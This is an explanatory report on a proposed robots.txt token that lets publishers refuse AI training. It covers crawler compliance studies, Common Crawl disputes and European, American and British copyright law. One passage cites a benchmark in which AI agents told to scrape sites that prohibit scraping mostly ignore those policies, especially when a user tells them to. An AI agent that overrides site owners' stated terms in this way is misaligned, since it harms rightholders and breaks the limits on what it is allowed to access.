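*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports higher figures for news sites, based on old robots.txt files saved by the HTTP Archive. Roughly 75% of the publishers in its sample had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point since mid-2023, including publishers that later lifted the block, for instance after signing a licence. Fewer than 10% of top retailers, which generally want chatbots to have information about their products, blocked AI crawlers.

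Publishers in IPTC's data also apply the old method of blocking crawlers by name unevenly. At least 8% of them block GPTBot but not Google-Extended, and 14% of those that block GPTBot do not block ClaudeBot. Some have presumably licensed their work to one company or worry about their standing with Google. Others may have missed a name, and the token would help them most. About half of the publishers block none of the crawlers on IPTC's list.

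### What server logs show about declared crawlers

The most detailed test of compliance comes from Duke University. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) analysed about 3.9 million requests made to 36 university-managed websites between 12 February and 29 March 2025. They identified 130 bots by their self-reported names.

The researchers also ran an experiment on one busy site, changing its robots.txt file every two weeks. One version barred most bots from everything except a single folder, and the strictest barred them from the whole site. The researchers calculated the share of each bot's requests that the file permitted. Under the strictest version, a bot scored 100% only if it requested robots.txt and nothing else.

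| Crawler | Company | One folder open | Whole site closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 30.5% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | 13.1% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 100% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 90.0% | 20.2% |
| Applebot | Apple | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 0% | 2.8% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers therefore obeyed robots.txt when it barred them completely. An earlier, smaller test by Liu and colleagues had a similar result. According to Kim and colleagues, seven AI bots visited the test sites, and all except Bytespider, the only one that had not promised to respect robots.txt, obeyed it.

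GPTBot's result with one folder open is more worrying, because about 70% of its requests went to pages that the file had closed. The token depends on the same kind of path rules when a site wants to refuse training on only some of its pages. GPTBot may have used a saved copy of the previous file for part of the fortnight, but the researchers did not test this. The numbers are also small, with 1,225 recorded visits from GPTBot and 684 from ClaudeBot across all 36 sites.

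Applebot's low score may be unfair. Under Apple's published policy, Applebot followed the rules for Googlebot if a file named Googlebot but not Applebot, and the Duke file allowed Googlebot.

The experiment cannot show whether Google or Microsoft complies, because the university exempted Googlebot and Bingbot from the stricter rules. Even without that exemption, no log could show whether Google honors a training opt-out, because Googlebot fetches the page whether or not the site has opted out.

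In the study, crawlers that collect AI data complied with a full refusal 77% of the time on average. The much-quoted average of 26% for bots is a poor measure of AI companies' compliance, because it includes general-purpose scraping tools that scored close to zero and gives more weight to bots that made more requests.

OpenAI's practice has probably changed since then for pages that ChatGPT fetches while answering a question. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put test pages on two of their own websites and asked AI services about them between September and November 2026. OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, never requested robots.txt. Anthropic's equivalent, Claude-User, had read the file within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests. The test sites allowed all crawlers, so the researchers could not observe whether ChatGPT-User would enter a page that was closed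 to it. But OpenAI's documentation says that for fetches a person starts, "robots.txt rules may not apply".

These fetches are used to answer users, not to train models, so they don't violate the token, but they leave OpenAI with a copy of the page. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the developer of Grok, all reuse fetched pages to answer other users. If OpenAI wanted to train on such a copy, it would have to check the token separately, because the program that made the copy never checked the token.

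### Undeclared scrapers and interested figures

All these scores depend on crawlers identifying themselves accurately. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's fetcher identifies itself as an ordinary browser on a Mac. It sent a median of six requests per question, and its requests came from more than a thousand networks over the whole study. A newspaper could not find these requests in its logs by searching for the crawler's name. The researchers could identify them only because they had given each service a web address with a different label.

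At Duke, bots with recognisable names made about 42% of the visits. The rest came from human readers and from programs that did not identify themselves, and nobody can calculate a compliance rate for those programs without first separating them from the human readers. Some scrapers also use a trusted bot's name. Kim and colleagues flagged 18 bots as possibly impersonated because their traffic came almost entirely from one network, with a few requests from others. For Googlebot, 33 of 9,103 visits looked suspicious. Impostors therefore explain little of the non-compliance in the study, although the university was already filtering some of them out.

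Scraping also no longer takes much skill. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested whether AI agents told to scrape a website comply with its policy, using 1,626 sites that explicitly prohibit scraping. Instructions to comply raised Claude's compliance rate to only 40.1%. When the user pasted the site's terms and robots.txt file into the prompt, the GPT, Claude and Gemini agents all complied more than 70% of the time, but Alibaba's Qwen complied 2.9% of the time. When the user told the agents to ignore the rules, GPT's rate was 11.7% and Grok's was 0.6%. A small data supplier could therefore tell an agent to collect the hospital article, and the agent would probably not refuse.

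Some widely repeated figures come from companies that sell services to publishers. One is from ScalePost, which tracks AI crawlers for them. According to Abu-Fadel, ScalePost counted about 1 billion requests from the four companies' crawlers over 30 days on more than 50 publisher properties, and 0.15% of those requests were for robots.txt. That percentage does not measure compliance, because a crawler may rely on one copy of the file for 24 hours while it fetches thousands of pages. The 0.15% amounts to 1.5 million requests, or up to 1,000 per property per day.

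Cloudflare, which sells bot blocking, reports that fetches triggered by questions to AI assistants grew more than 15-fold on its network over 2025, a figure that Chen and colleagues cite. Cloudflare sees a great deal of web traffic and may well be right, but it gains customers when publishers worry about AI traffic. The figure also doesn't show whether the fetchers obeyed robots.txt.

### Six routes around the token

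Suppose every company in the agreement reads the token correctly. The hospital article could still reach a training set in these ways:

| Route | Does the token cover it? | Have the four companies promised to cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A copy the company made before the refusal | Unclear, because the draft leaves the timing open | Not explicitly |
| A copy in Common Crawl or another archive | Covers training on the copy, but not the archiving | No |
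| A syndicated or quoted copy on another site | No, the other site's file applies | No |
| A dataset the company buys | Yes, if the data still includes the page's address | No |
| Text that a user uploads | Probably not, if the text has no address | No |
| Training by a company outside the agreement | Yes, but the company has not agreed to read it | Does not apply |

The companies differ on pages crawled before an opt-out. Microsoft will apply the preference as it crawls, according to Rijo, so an article that Bingbot fetched in 2025 may stay available for training until Bingbot visits again. Google may be able to exclude older copies, because its Google-Extended token governs the training of future Gemini models and not the crawl. If the shared opt-out works the same way, a refusal in 2027 could cover a copy from 2025.

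No setting on the newspaper's own site applies to syndicated copies. If the newspaper sells the investigation to a national news portal, the portal's robots.txt file determines whether that copy is open to training. OpenAI made the same point in a position paper for the 2024 workshop on AI preferences, which called robots.txt "an incomplete solution" because people quote, review and repost content on sites its creators do not control. The newspaper can require the portal to add the token as a condition of the sale, but it has no such agreement with a blog that copies six paragraphs.

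Critics of the agreement mention purchased data more than any other route. Abu-Fadel reports that Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company that represents online publishers, told Digiday that the four companies have not promised to avoid buying from scrapers or using Common Crawl. Bannister is right, but the definition of AI training covers any use of a page to change a generative model, whoever collected the page. A company that followed that definition would look up the token for every address in a dataset it bought, which it could not do if the supplier had removed the addresses.

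Some publishers already try to block companies that sell web data. In IPTC's sample, 32% disallow a crawler from Webhose and 31% disallow Diffbot. These rules work only against companies whose crawlers identify themselves.

User uploads are harder to trace. A reader might paste the whole investigation into a chatbot and ask for a summary, and the company might later train on the conversation. That would count as AI training under the vocabulary draft, which exempts material from users only in its definition of AI use. But nothing in the pasted text links it to the newspaper's robots.txt file, so the company would have to recognise the article to find the refusal.

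The newspaper still needs rules that name the crawlers of companies outside the agreement. At Duke, such a rule would have worked against Amazonbot but not Bytespider. Kim and colleagues give no individual result for Meta's training crawler, though it was the fifth most active bot in their data.

### Publishers and Common Crawl

Common Crawl is the best-documented of these routes. It has archived the web since 2008 and adds several billion pages a month, which anyone can download for free. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the New York Times, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, said Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, a model from 2020.

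Common Crawl does not train chatbots itself, so the token does not apply to it. A newspaper that wants to stay out of future archives has to disallow CCBot by name. Publishers have some doubts about how Common Crawl handles such refusals, but their dispute with it is mainly about pages it has already collected.

In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) published an "Opt-Out Registry" of the sites whose owners had sent it legal requests, to alert users of its archive to those requests. It said it was committed to honouring legitimate requests. Two months later, The Atlantic reported that the archive still contained material from the New York Times, which Common Crawl had agreed to remove, and from publishers represented by the Danish Rights Alliance, whose request it had confirmed.

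On 29 April 2026 the News Media Alliance, a trade body for American publishers, wrote to Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta. Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) counts 20 publishers behind the letter, among them CNN, NBC and USA Today. In News Media Alliance's *Letter to Common Crawl 4.29.2026* (2026), the publishers welcome Common Crawl's commitment not to crawl sites with a suitable robots.txt file, but they call it insufficient and ask how often Common Crawl checks the file for changes. Some members said they had asked for removals more than two and a half years earlier without result. The letter asks Common Crawl to:

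- remove a publisher's content from the archive swiftly on request;
- state publicly that it does not own the content and cannot authorise its use;
- change its terms to prohibit the use of the archive for AI;
- warn users on the registry that using the listed publishers' content for AI would breach those terms.

The last request reflects a gap in the registry, which lists the sites that asked Common Crawl not to crawl them but has no instruction to leave those sites' older pages out of training. An AI developer could read the registry and still train on those pages.

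In their letter, the publishers also argue that Common Crawl invites AI training, because its terms make users responsible for any resulting legal claims. The clause shows that Common Crawl expects such use, but a cautious archive might include it without encouraging training. The publishers' point about money is stronger. By their count, donors linked to AI companies or data brokers gave over 60% of Common Crawl's donations in 2024, and more than half of that came from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Schmidt Foundation. Tobitt names founder Gil Elbaz's family trust as the main funder, which could still be true over the organisation's whole history. Either way, Anthropic and OpenAI, which both back the token, help fund an archive that the token does not restrict.

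In June another trade body, Digital Content Next, wrote in a cease-and-desist letter that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was complying with a request, then said much later that the cost of technical problems had prevented it. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter. After The Atlantic's report, Skrenta had denied lying to publishers and said that nobody at Common Crawl had claimed removal was "instantaneous or complete". By June the registry listed more than 900 news sites under the Alliance's entry. In its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), Common Crawl said it was still refining the registry and taking part in the IETF's work on AI preferences.

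Removal would affect only future downloads. A developer who saved the archive in 2023 would still have the newspaper's pages, even if Common Crawl deleted them in 2026.

The archive could nevertheless make the token easier to honour, because Common Crawl saves robots.txt files along with pages. The researchers who surveyed the top million sites used those files to trace refusals back to January 2023. A developer could use them to look up what a site preferred when CCBot visited. Files saved before October 2026 don't contain the token, so the developer would also have to check the newspaper's current file to find its refusal.

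Publishers also worried that AI companies would scrape the Internet Archive, which preserves old versions of web pages, for training data. More than 340 American local news sites limit the Archive's access, according to a Nieman Lab count cited in a June 2026 post on Techdirt's *internet archive* page. The token would not have addressed the publishers' worry, and blocking the Archive leaves a thinner public record of local news.

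### Why training is hard to check

Nearly all the evidence above about training crawlers comes from server logs. If the newspaper blocks GPTBot with an ordinary robots.txt rule, any request GPTBot makes for the hospital article is a violation, and the newspaper can see it in its logs. If the newspaper uses only the token, GPTBot may request the article, but OpenAI may not train on it. Training would happen later, inside OpenAI, so the newspaper's logs would not show the violation. A site that replaced its crawler rules with the token would lose its only direct way to catch a violation.

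The newspaper's simplest test of the finished model is to switch off web search, give the chatbot the opening of the investigation and ask it to continue. If it produces several paragraphs word for word, the text was almost certainly in its training data. If it doesn't, that is weak evidence that the text was left out, because models reproduce only a small part of their training data and companies filter out long quotations.

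A membership test is more sensitive. It measures how predictable each word of the article is to the model and compares the result with similar text that cannot have been in the training data. The tester needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full. Comparable text is also hard to find, since articles differ in subject, style and date, and an article may be predictable because the model was trained on other reports of the same events. If a test wrongly flags 5% of unseen articles, a newspaper that checks 1,000 articles should expect about 50 false matches even if the company trained on none of them.

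The newspaper could get a cleaner comparison by planting text. It could invent 1,000 similar sentences, publish one at random and keep the others private. The published sentence would have only a one in 1,000 chance of being the most predictable to a model that hadn't trained on it. But a sentence that appears once in a huge dataset may have no measurable effect on the model, and developers' duplicate filters may remove a sentence repeated on every page.

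This approach already works for live retrieval. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) uses planted text to link scrapers to the chatbots they supply, and Chen and colleagues planted codes in their pages to show which fetch supplied an answer. Detecting use in training is slower and less certain, because a new model may not appear for months and may never repeat the planted text.

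A positive result from any of these tests would still not show how the article got into the training data. OpenAI could have ignored the token, or it could have got the text from the portal that bought the investigation. The newspaper could narrow this down by planting one sentence in the pages it serves to GPTBot and a different one in those it serves to CCBot, but this would only trace copies that those crawlers made themselves.

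An auditor with access to the training data could answer the question more directly by searching for the newspaper's addresses and comparing the date of each copy with the site's robots.txt file at the time. Researchers can already do part of this with open datasets. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) checked the sources of a public dataset of images and captions. Of about 1.1 million samples from the dataset's 50 largest domains, 90% came from sites whose robots.txt completely disallowed at least one bot but not all bots. The disallowed bots might have had nothing to do with AI, so the result does not mean that 90% of the samples were collected despite an opt-out from AI training.

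Commercial developers rarely open their datasets to outsiders, and an auditor who does get access has to trust that the company has handed over everything. Web addresses may also have been lost when the company cleaned the text or had another model rewrite it.

Published summaries are less demanding for the companies. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's template includes a list of the domains they scraped most. A national newspaper could learn from this list that a developer had used its site, but a regional one might be too small to appear. Even a listed site would not learn which articles the developer used or whether it collected them before the site opted out.

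## What legal force the opt-out has

The opt-out's legal effect depends on the country. In the European Union, a copyright holder who refuses AI training in robots.txt can make otherwise lawful copying an infringement. In the United States, the opt-out is mostly a request, because the law may allow an AI company to copy a page even if its owner objects. The United Kingdom has no general exception for commercial AI training, so a newspaper there keeps its rights without opting out.

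### The European exception for text and data mining

A developer has to copy an article in order to train on it, and copyright normally reserves copying to the rightholder. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, which Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, quotes the directive as defining broadly enough to include any automated analysis of digital text that generates information. The exception works in four steps:

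1. The developer must have lawful access to the article.
2. It may then copy the article for text and data mining without asking or paying.
3. The rightholder can prevent this by expressly reserving the right to mine the article "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means if the article is online.
4. After that, the developer needs a licence, and copying without one is infringement.

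The vocabulary draft lets each company decide how to treat a site that has stated no preference. In Europe, Article 4 allows developers to copy from a site that has not opted out, so a newspaper that does nothing can have its articles copied without its agreement.

A separate exception, in Article 3, lets research organisations mine works for scientific research, and rightholders cannot opt out of it. So a university could lawfully include the hospital article in its dataset despite the token.

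Lawyers have disputed whether training a generative model counts as text and data mining. The question reached the EU's highest court in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's lawsuit over Gemini. On 3 November 2026, four days after the companies announced the token, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, concluded that the text and data mining exception generally covers training. His opinion does not bind the judges, who are only beginning to deliberate (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, press release, 2026), but the court often follows such opinions (Cornelißen, *EuGH-Gutachten*, 2026).

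This part of the opinion is also weaker than the rest. Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He added that some of his views on these hypothetical questions were provisional. The judges could decide the case without ruling on training. Other publishers may face the same problem, since a newspaper that has reserved its rights still has to show that somebody used its work.

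### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The directive lets a newspaper sue for infringement, and the EU's AI Act adds a duty that regulators can enforce. Article 53(1)(c) of the Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4 of the directive. Under a recital to the Act, this duty should apply wherever the training takes place. That matters because the four companies behind the token are American. But a recital only guides interpretation, and courts may not accept that EU copyright rules apply to training outside the EU.

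The European Commission's AI Office supervises this duty. It gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, according to the Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The newspaper would not receive this money and would still have to bring its own copyright claim to get compensation.

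The Act does not specify which signals a company must read. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, is more precise. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all signed it, and Meta has not. In Measure 1.3, signatories make two commitments:

- Their crawlers will read and follow robots.txt, as well as any later version that the IETF shows to be technically feasible for AI companies and publishers.
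- They will respect other suitable machine-readable protocols, if a standards organisation has adopted them or if a process at EU level has identified them.

Companies that haven't signed the code are still bound by the Act's duty and must show compliance in some other way. For companies that have signed, Measure 1.3 covers crawling but not data obtained in other ways. If OpenAI bought a dataset containing the hospital article, the commitment on crawlers might not apply, but OpenAI would still need an exception or a licence for the copies it made in training.

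### What courts have accepted as machine-readable

The directive does not define "machine-readable", and the best-known dispute about the term concerns an opt-out written in a website's terms of use. LAION, a non-profit, downloaded a picture by the German photographer Robert Kneschke in 2021 while building a dataset of images and captions. The picture was on a photo agency's website, whose terms prohibited automated downloading, and Kneschke sued. In 2024 a Hamburg court suggested that ordinary language might be enough, since AI can now understand it. The appeal court took a stricter view in December 2025, finding that Kneschke had not shown that the software available in 2021 could have recognised the opt-out and acted on it. The subtitle of Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* calls such opt-outs machine-readable but "still not actionable".

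An Amsterdam court considered robots.txt in 2024, in a case Dutch publishers brought against HowardsHome, a news-monitoring service. The publishers' robots.txt files listed several AI crawlers, including GPTBot, but not HowardsHome's. The court did not accept this as a reservation of rights against HowardsHome. The token could prevent that result because it covers a use of the content, so publishers do not need to know who is crawling.

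Cornelißen reports that Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a common way to opt out and also names Google-Extended. In Szpunar's view, even terms of use may be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand them. The Hamburg appeal court's approach is similar, because it also depends on what software can do at the time. A newspaper's reservation could therefore become valid as crawlers improve, even if its wording stays the same.

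Google argued that publishers who leave articles freely accessible implicitly agree to let chatbots use them. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Szpunar rejected this argument. One reason, quoted in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026), is that blocking the bots could affect how a site appears in search engines. This reasoning concerned live answers, which the token does not cover. Szpunar would find infringement in those answers if the chatbot gets around a paywall or similar barrier, or if its answer follows the article's wording so closely that a reader no longer needs the original.

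### Whether an individual's draft can reserve rights

Kelley's draft has no formal standing at the IETF, but Article 4 does not require a formal standard. Google-Extended is only a name that Google invented, and Szpunar still treats it as a means of opting out. The token's status matters more under the Code of Practice, which relies on standards organisations and agreed lists:

| Legal test | Does the token meet it? |
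| --- | --- |
| Article 4: an express reservation made in an appropriate manner | Probably, at least against a company that reads it |
| Code: instructions that follow the current robots.txt standard | Arguable |
| Code: a later IETF version of robots.txt | No, unless the IETF approves it |
| Code: another protocol adopted by a standards organisation | No |
| Code: a protocol identified at EU level | No, since there is no agreed list |

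The second row is arguable because the token's group follows the format of RFC 9309, but the standard covers only what a crawler may fetch. A crawler that treats `__usage_ai-training` as the name of some other crawler, and ignores it, is following the standard. The code clearly does cover a group that names GPTBot, which gives publishers a legal reason to keep their older rules.

The token should become a strong reservation of rights against the four companies once they support it. Google could hardly argue in court in 2028 that its crawlers could not understand a signal it had promised to honour. A small developer that has never heard of the token has a better defence, but that defence weakens as more companies adopt the token.

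Another possible objection is that the token expresses a "preference", while the directive requires rightholders to reserve their rights "expressly". A newspaper can deal with this by adding a comment, which crawlers ignore but a judge can read:

```
# We reserve our rights under Article 4(3)
# of Directive (EU) 2019/790.
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The token also reserves less than the directive allows, because it covers only generative AI training. A newspaper that wants to reserve its rights over all text and data mining would need another signal, such as TDMRep.

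No court seems to have settled what happens if a developer copies the hospital article before the newspaper adds the token and trains on it afterwards. The first copy is lawful, and the directive lets developers keep such copies for as long as they need them for mining. But Szpunar finds that copying happens both before and during training, so the newspaper could argue that the later copying needed its own permission. The developer would reply that the exception is of little use if a rightholder can cancel it halfway through a project.

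### The Commission's unfinished list

The Commission tried to settle which signals companies must read. It consulted AI developers, rightholders and others until 23 January 2026 so that it could publish a list of generally agreed protocols. It planned to review the list at least every two years, according to CMS's *AI Training vs Copyright* (2026). The consultation started from seven techniques identified in an earlier study by the EU's intellectual property office.

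The result was "strong disagreement", according to *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, a summary by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies. The Commission held a workshop on 2 June and published a report on it within about a week, according to CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026). *Copyright & AI*, an early September article by the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology industry group, reports that participants also disagreed at the workshop and that the Commission postponed the second one, which it had expected to produce an agreement. In its written reply to the European Parliament, the Commission also described the process as continuing.

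The Disruptive Competition Project argues that none of the seven techniques is suitable and that the Commission should leave the work to the IETF. It objects most to TDMRep, which it says adds nothing to what robots.txt can already do, and to metadata in files, which websites routinely strip out. It also complains that the Commission left technology trade associations out of the workshops. One would expect these arguments from an industry that already reads robots.txt and would have to build support for anything else, but the complaint about metadata is fair.

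Both sides want more certainty. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for, concludes that an opt-out needs clear criteria for a valid reservation and, in practice, a standard machine-readable form. The token could supply that form for AI training, but it would currently have trouble getting onto the Commission's list. According to AEPO-ARTIS, an association of performers' organisations, one criterion for the list is that rightholders have widely adopted the protocol, and the token did not exist when the consultation closed.

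### When the site does not own the copyright

Only a rightholder can reserve rights under Article 4, but the person who edits robots.txt may not be one. The hospital article might contain text by a staff reporter and a photograph by a freelancer. The newspaper can reserve rights in the text if it owns the copyright. Whether it can also reserve rights in the photograph depends on its contract with the freelancer.

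The first Hamburg court thought Kneschke could rely on the photo agency's reservation. That seems sensible, because a crawler cannot check who owns each picture on a page. However, this view does not help a photographer whose work appears on a site that has not opted out. A newspaper that writes `Allow: /` under the token cannot give away rights it does not own, but the photographer may have no reservation that a crawler could find.

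European newspapers also have a separate right over the online use of their press publications, which they hold even if a freelancer keeps the copyright. In Szpunar's opinion, training is not an "online use", so this right would not cover it. Like Company relies only on the press publishers' right and claims no copyright in its articles. A newspaper in that position would have no right of its own to reserve against training, and the token in its robots.txt file would have legal force only on behalf of its authors.

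Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, points out that robots.txt doesn't help artists whose pictures circulate through marketplaces or by email. The Commission is therefore studying a central registry that would identify works by digital fingerprints of their content. A photographer could register a picture once, and a developer could find the reservation even if someone had copied the file to another site and renamed it. According to Pinsent Masons, the study found that this technology could make opt-outs more effective. It would suit photographs better than news reports, which other sites often rewrite.

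### Fair use in the United States

American copyright law has no equivalent of Article 4. AI companies there rely on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors:

- the purpose of the use, including whether it is transformative, meaning that it adds something new;
- the nature of the original work;
- how much of the work the user copied;
- the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

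Whether the owner objected is not one of the fair use factors. In a 1994 case about the rap group 2 Live Crew, which had been refused permission to parody the song "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court said that a fair use needs no permission and that the refusal did not count against the group. By the same reasoning, a newspaper's refusal, or the lack of one, would not change whether training on its articles was fair use.

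A court might also treat a site's failure to opt out as permission to copy. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a judge found that an author who knew how to keep Google from showing stored copies of web pages, and chose not to, had in effect licensed the copies. A New York judge rejected a similar argument in 2013, when the monitoring service Meltwater claimed that the absence of a robots.txt restriction gave it a licence to copy Associated Press stories. If the token becomes common, AI companies may use the argument against sites that never adopted it. Adding the token protects a newspaper against this argument, even if it doesn't otherwise help the newspaper's case.

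An opt-out could also affect the fourth factor, because newspapers that can refuse training and then sell permission have a better argument that unlicensed training costs them sales. In a motion of 4 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) argues that the law does not recognise lost licence fees of this kind as harm. The usual reason is that counting such fees is circular, since an owner can claim a lost fee for any use, including one that needs no licence. The two federal judges who ruled on generative AI training in 2025 both accepted this reasoning.

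### How the training cases stand

Those two judges disagreed about other kinds of market harm. In a case against Anthropic, William Alsup held that training on books was fair use and did not count competing books that a model might help people write as market harm. Two days later, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had presented too little evidence, but he suggested that large numbers of AI-written books could defeat fair use in other cases. An earlier ruling, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, rejected the fair use defense of a company that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material. That tool did not generate text, and the case has since gone to an appeals court.

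Dozens of cases are pending, according to Claims Journal's *Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The most important for news publishers is the New York Times's 2023 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September, OpenAI asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule on fair use in the related book cases without a trial.

On 1 September the federal government filed in support of OpenAI in the New York Times copyright case, saying that the public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm" (Richer 2026, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case*). Sag, a copyright scholar who has argued for a similar position in the Ross case, says the government counts market harm only when the new work substitutes for the protected expression, not when it merely competes for readers. The filing does not bind Judge Stein. It is more favourable to AI companies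 than the Copyright Office's May 2025 report, which treated each case as depending on its facts (Lowenstein Sandler, *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*).

Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Judge Alsup had ruled that Anthropic could train on books but could not build a permanent library from pirated copies, and the settlement followed from the second finding. It pays about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate collections. It covers only those books and past conduct, gives Anthropic no licence for future training, and leaves authors free to sue over what its models produce. It doesn't cover news articles that a crawler copied from open websites, so a publisher can't cite it as proof that AI companies must pay to train on web pages.

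### Robots.txt as a lock or a sign

American publishers have also tried to use Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis, which publishes technology and entertainment sites, argued that GPTBot did this by ignoring the robots.txt files on those sites.

Judge Stein dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025. According to Goldman's *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, he compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign because a crawler can reach the page by ignoring the request. Three days later, in *Opinion & Order* (2025), he also refused to let Ziff Davis add claims about industry practice and about how OpenAI had changed GPTBot.

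The ruling is persuasive on Section 1201. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* contrasts it with a case about World of Warcraft, in which players could not reach parts of the game on the company's server without passing its anti-cheat software. A login page or a paywall works more like that software than like robots.txt. The token is even less like a lock than robots.txt is, since it isn't even a request for the crawler to stay away.

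Goldman, a law professor, stresses that the decision leaves other legal theories open, including trespass and computer misuse, although scrapers will probably cite it in those cases too. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Is Your Site's Robots.txt Giving Content to AI Models for Free?* identifies breach of contract as the other main theory. A newspaper's terms of use could require visitors to respect the token. The newspaper would then have to show that the AI company had accepted those terms, which is much easier if the company had to create an account than if its crawler requested a public page.

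Some people do not want such signals to become binding. In its review of 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, counts technical standards among the ways rightholders try to control fair uses. If courts enforced every refusal in robots.txt, a site could also use the file to stop researchers or critics from making copies that the law permits.

### OpenAI's two posts of 30 October

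On the day OpenAI announced support for the token, which gives publishers a way to refuse training, it also published "Fair use benefits everyone", part of a campaign to establish that it does not need their permission. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* lists that post beside a note that authors, journalists, librarians and others had filed briefs supporting fair use for AI training.

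The two positions are compatible. Soon after the Times sued, OpenAI wrote that training is fair use but that it provides an opt-out "because it's the right thing to do". The token continues that policy in a more convenient form. In the United States, then, OpenAI is offering to leave out articles it believes it may lawfully use. If the courts agree about fair use, it could later narrow or withdraw the offer without infringing copyright. OpenAI's definition of "foundational" training is particularly important to publishers because the company will be free to choose it.

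The promise may still have some legal weight. American regulators can act against companies that mislead people about their practices, so a company that announced support for the token and then ignored it would risk enforcement. OpenAI would also struggle to convince a judge that excluding unwilling publishers is impractical once it has built a system to do so. But a working opt-out helps OpenAI argue that publishers who object already have a remedy and do not need a new law.

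OpenAI's description of the effort as voluntary is only partly right in Europe. The company may choose whether to support this particular token, but the AI Act requires it to respect valid reservations of rights, whatever American courts decide about fair use.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's copyright exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies the hospital article in Britain to train a commercial chatbot generally needs a licence, whether or not the newspaper uses the token. In December 2024 the government proposed a wider exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's, which musicians, authors and publishers strongly opposed. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI also criticised the opt-out, telling the government that unclear technical standards in the EU had left both sides unsure which methods were valid. The government has since moved away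 from the proposal, and Tech Jack Solutions describes a British shift in 2026 towards licensing first. The present law applies only to copying in the UK. Getty Images dropped its main training claim against Stability AI for lack of evidence that the training had happened there, and in November 2025 the High Court held that the finished model was not an infringing copy. A British newspaper therefore depends largely on the companies' promise to honour the token when a chatbot is trained in the United States, apart from the separate competition rules that the UK applies to Google.

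## Whether the opt-out improves publishers' position

The token makes it easier for publishers to refuse AI training, but it probably adds little to their bargaining power. It doesn't cover AI answers, which many publishers see as the more urgent threat to their income. It also does little to reduce their dependence on Google, which uses the same crawled pages for search results and for the AI answers above them.

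### The case for the token

The token saves work, especially for small sites. According to the IAB's workshop report, publishers had to find out from each AI company how to refuse training, then keep watching for new companies and policy changes. A local news site with two reporters probably can't give this job to a web team, as a national newspaper can, so it is more likely to miss a crawler.

The refusal also covers companies the newspaper has never heard of, if they choose to read the token. If a start-up adds support for the token in 2028, a refusal the newspaper wrote in 2026 will apply from the start-up's first crawl of the site.

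The token also leaves a clearer record of what the newspaper wanted. If a robots.txt file bars GPTBot but not ClaudeBot, Anthropic could argue that the newspaper objected only to OpenAI, even if it had simply forgotten to list ClaudeBot. A general refusal of AI training rules out this argument, and a dated copy of the file shows when the refusal began.

Opting out can also help a publisher sell licences, because an AI company has little reason to pay for articles it can use for free. A newspaper that refuses all AI companies by default can offer a licence as an exception.

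Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company for online publishers, called the token "window dressing" but still saw some use in it. Abu-Fadel reports that he described it as "one other arrow to put in your quiver".

### Publishers still have to act

Sasson advises sites to add the token now because no rule already in their robots.txt files counts as a shared training preference. A newspaper that has blocked AI crawlers by name since 2023 is therefore treated as having "no preference" until it adds the token.

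Alex Springer, technical lead at SPUR, a publishers' coalition that works on standards, objects that the draft treats training as permitted unless a publisher opts out. Strictly speaking, a site without the token has expressed no preference under Kelley's draft, and each company decides whether to train on it. But Springer is right about the likely result, since AI companies have generally trained on pages whose owners did not object.

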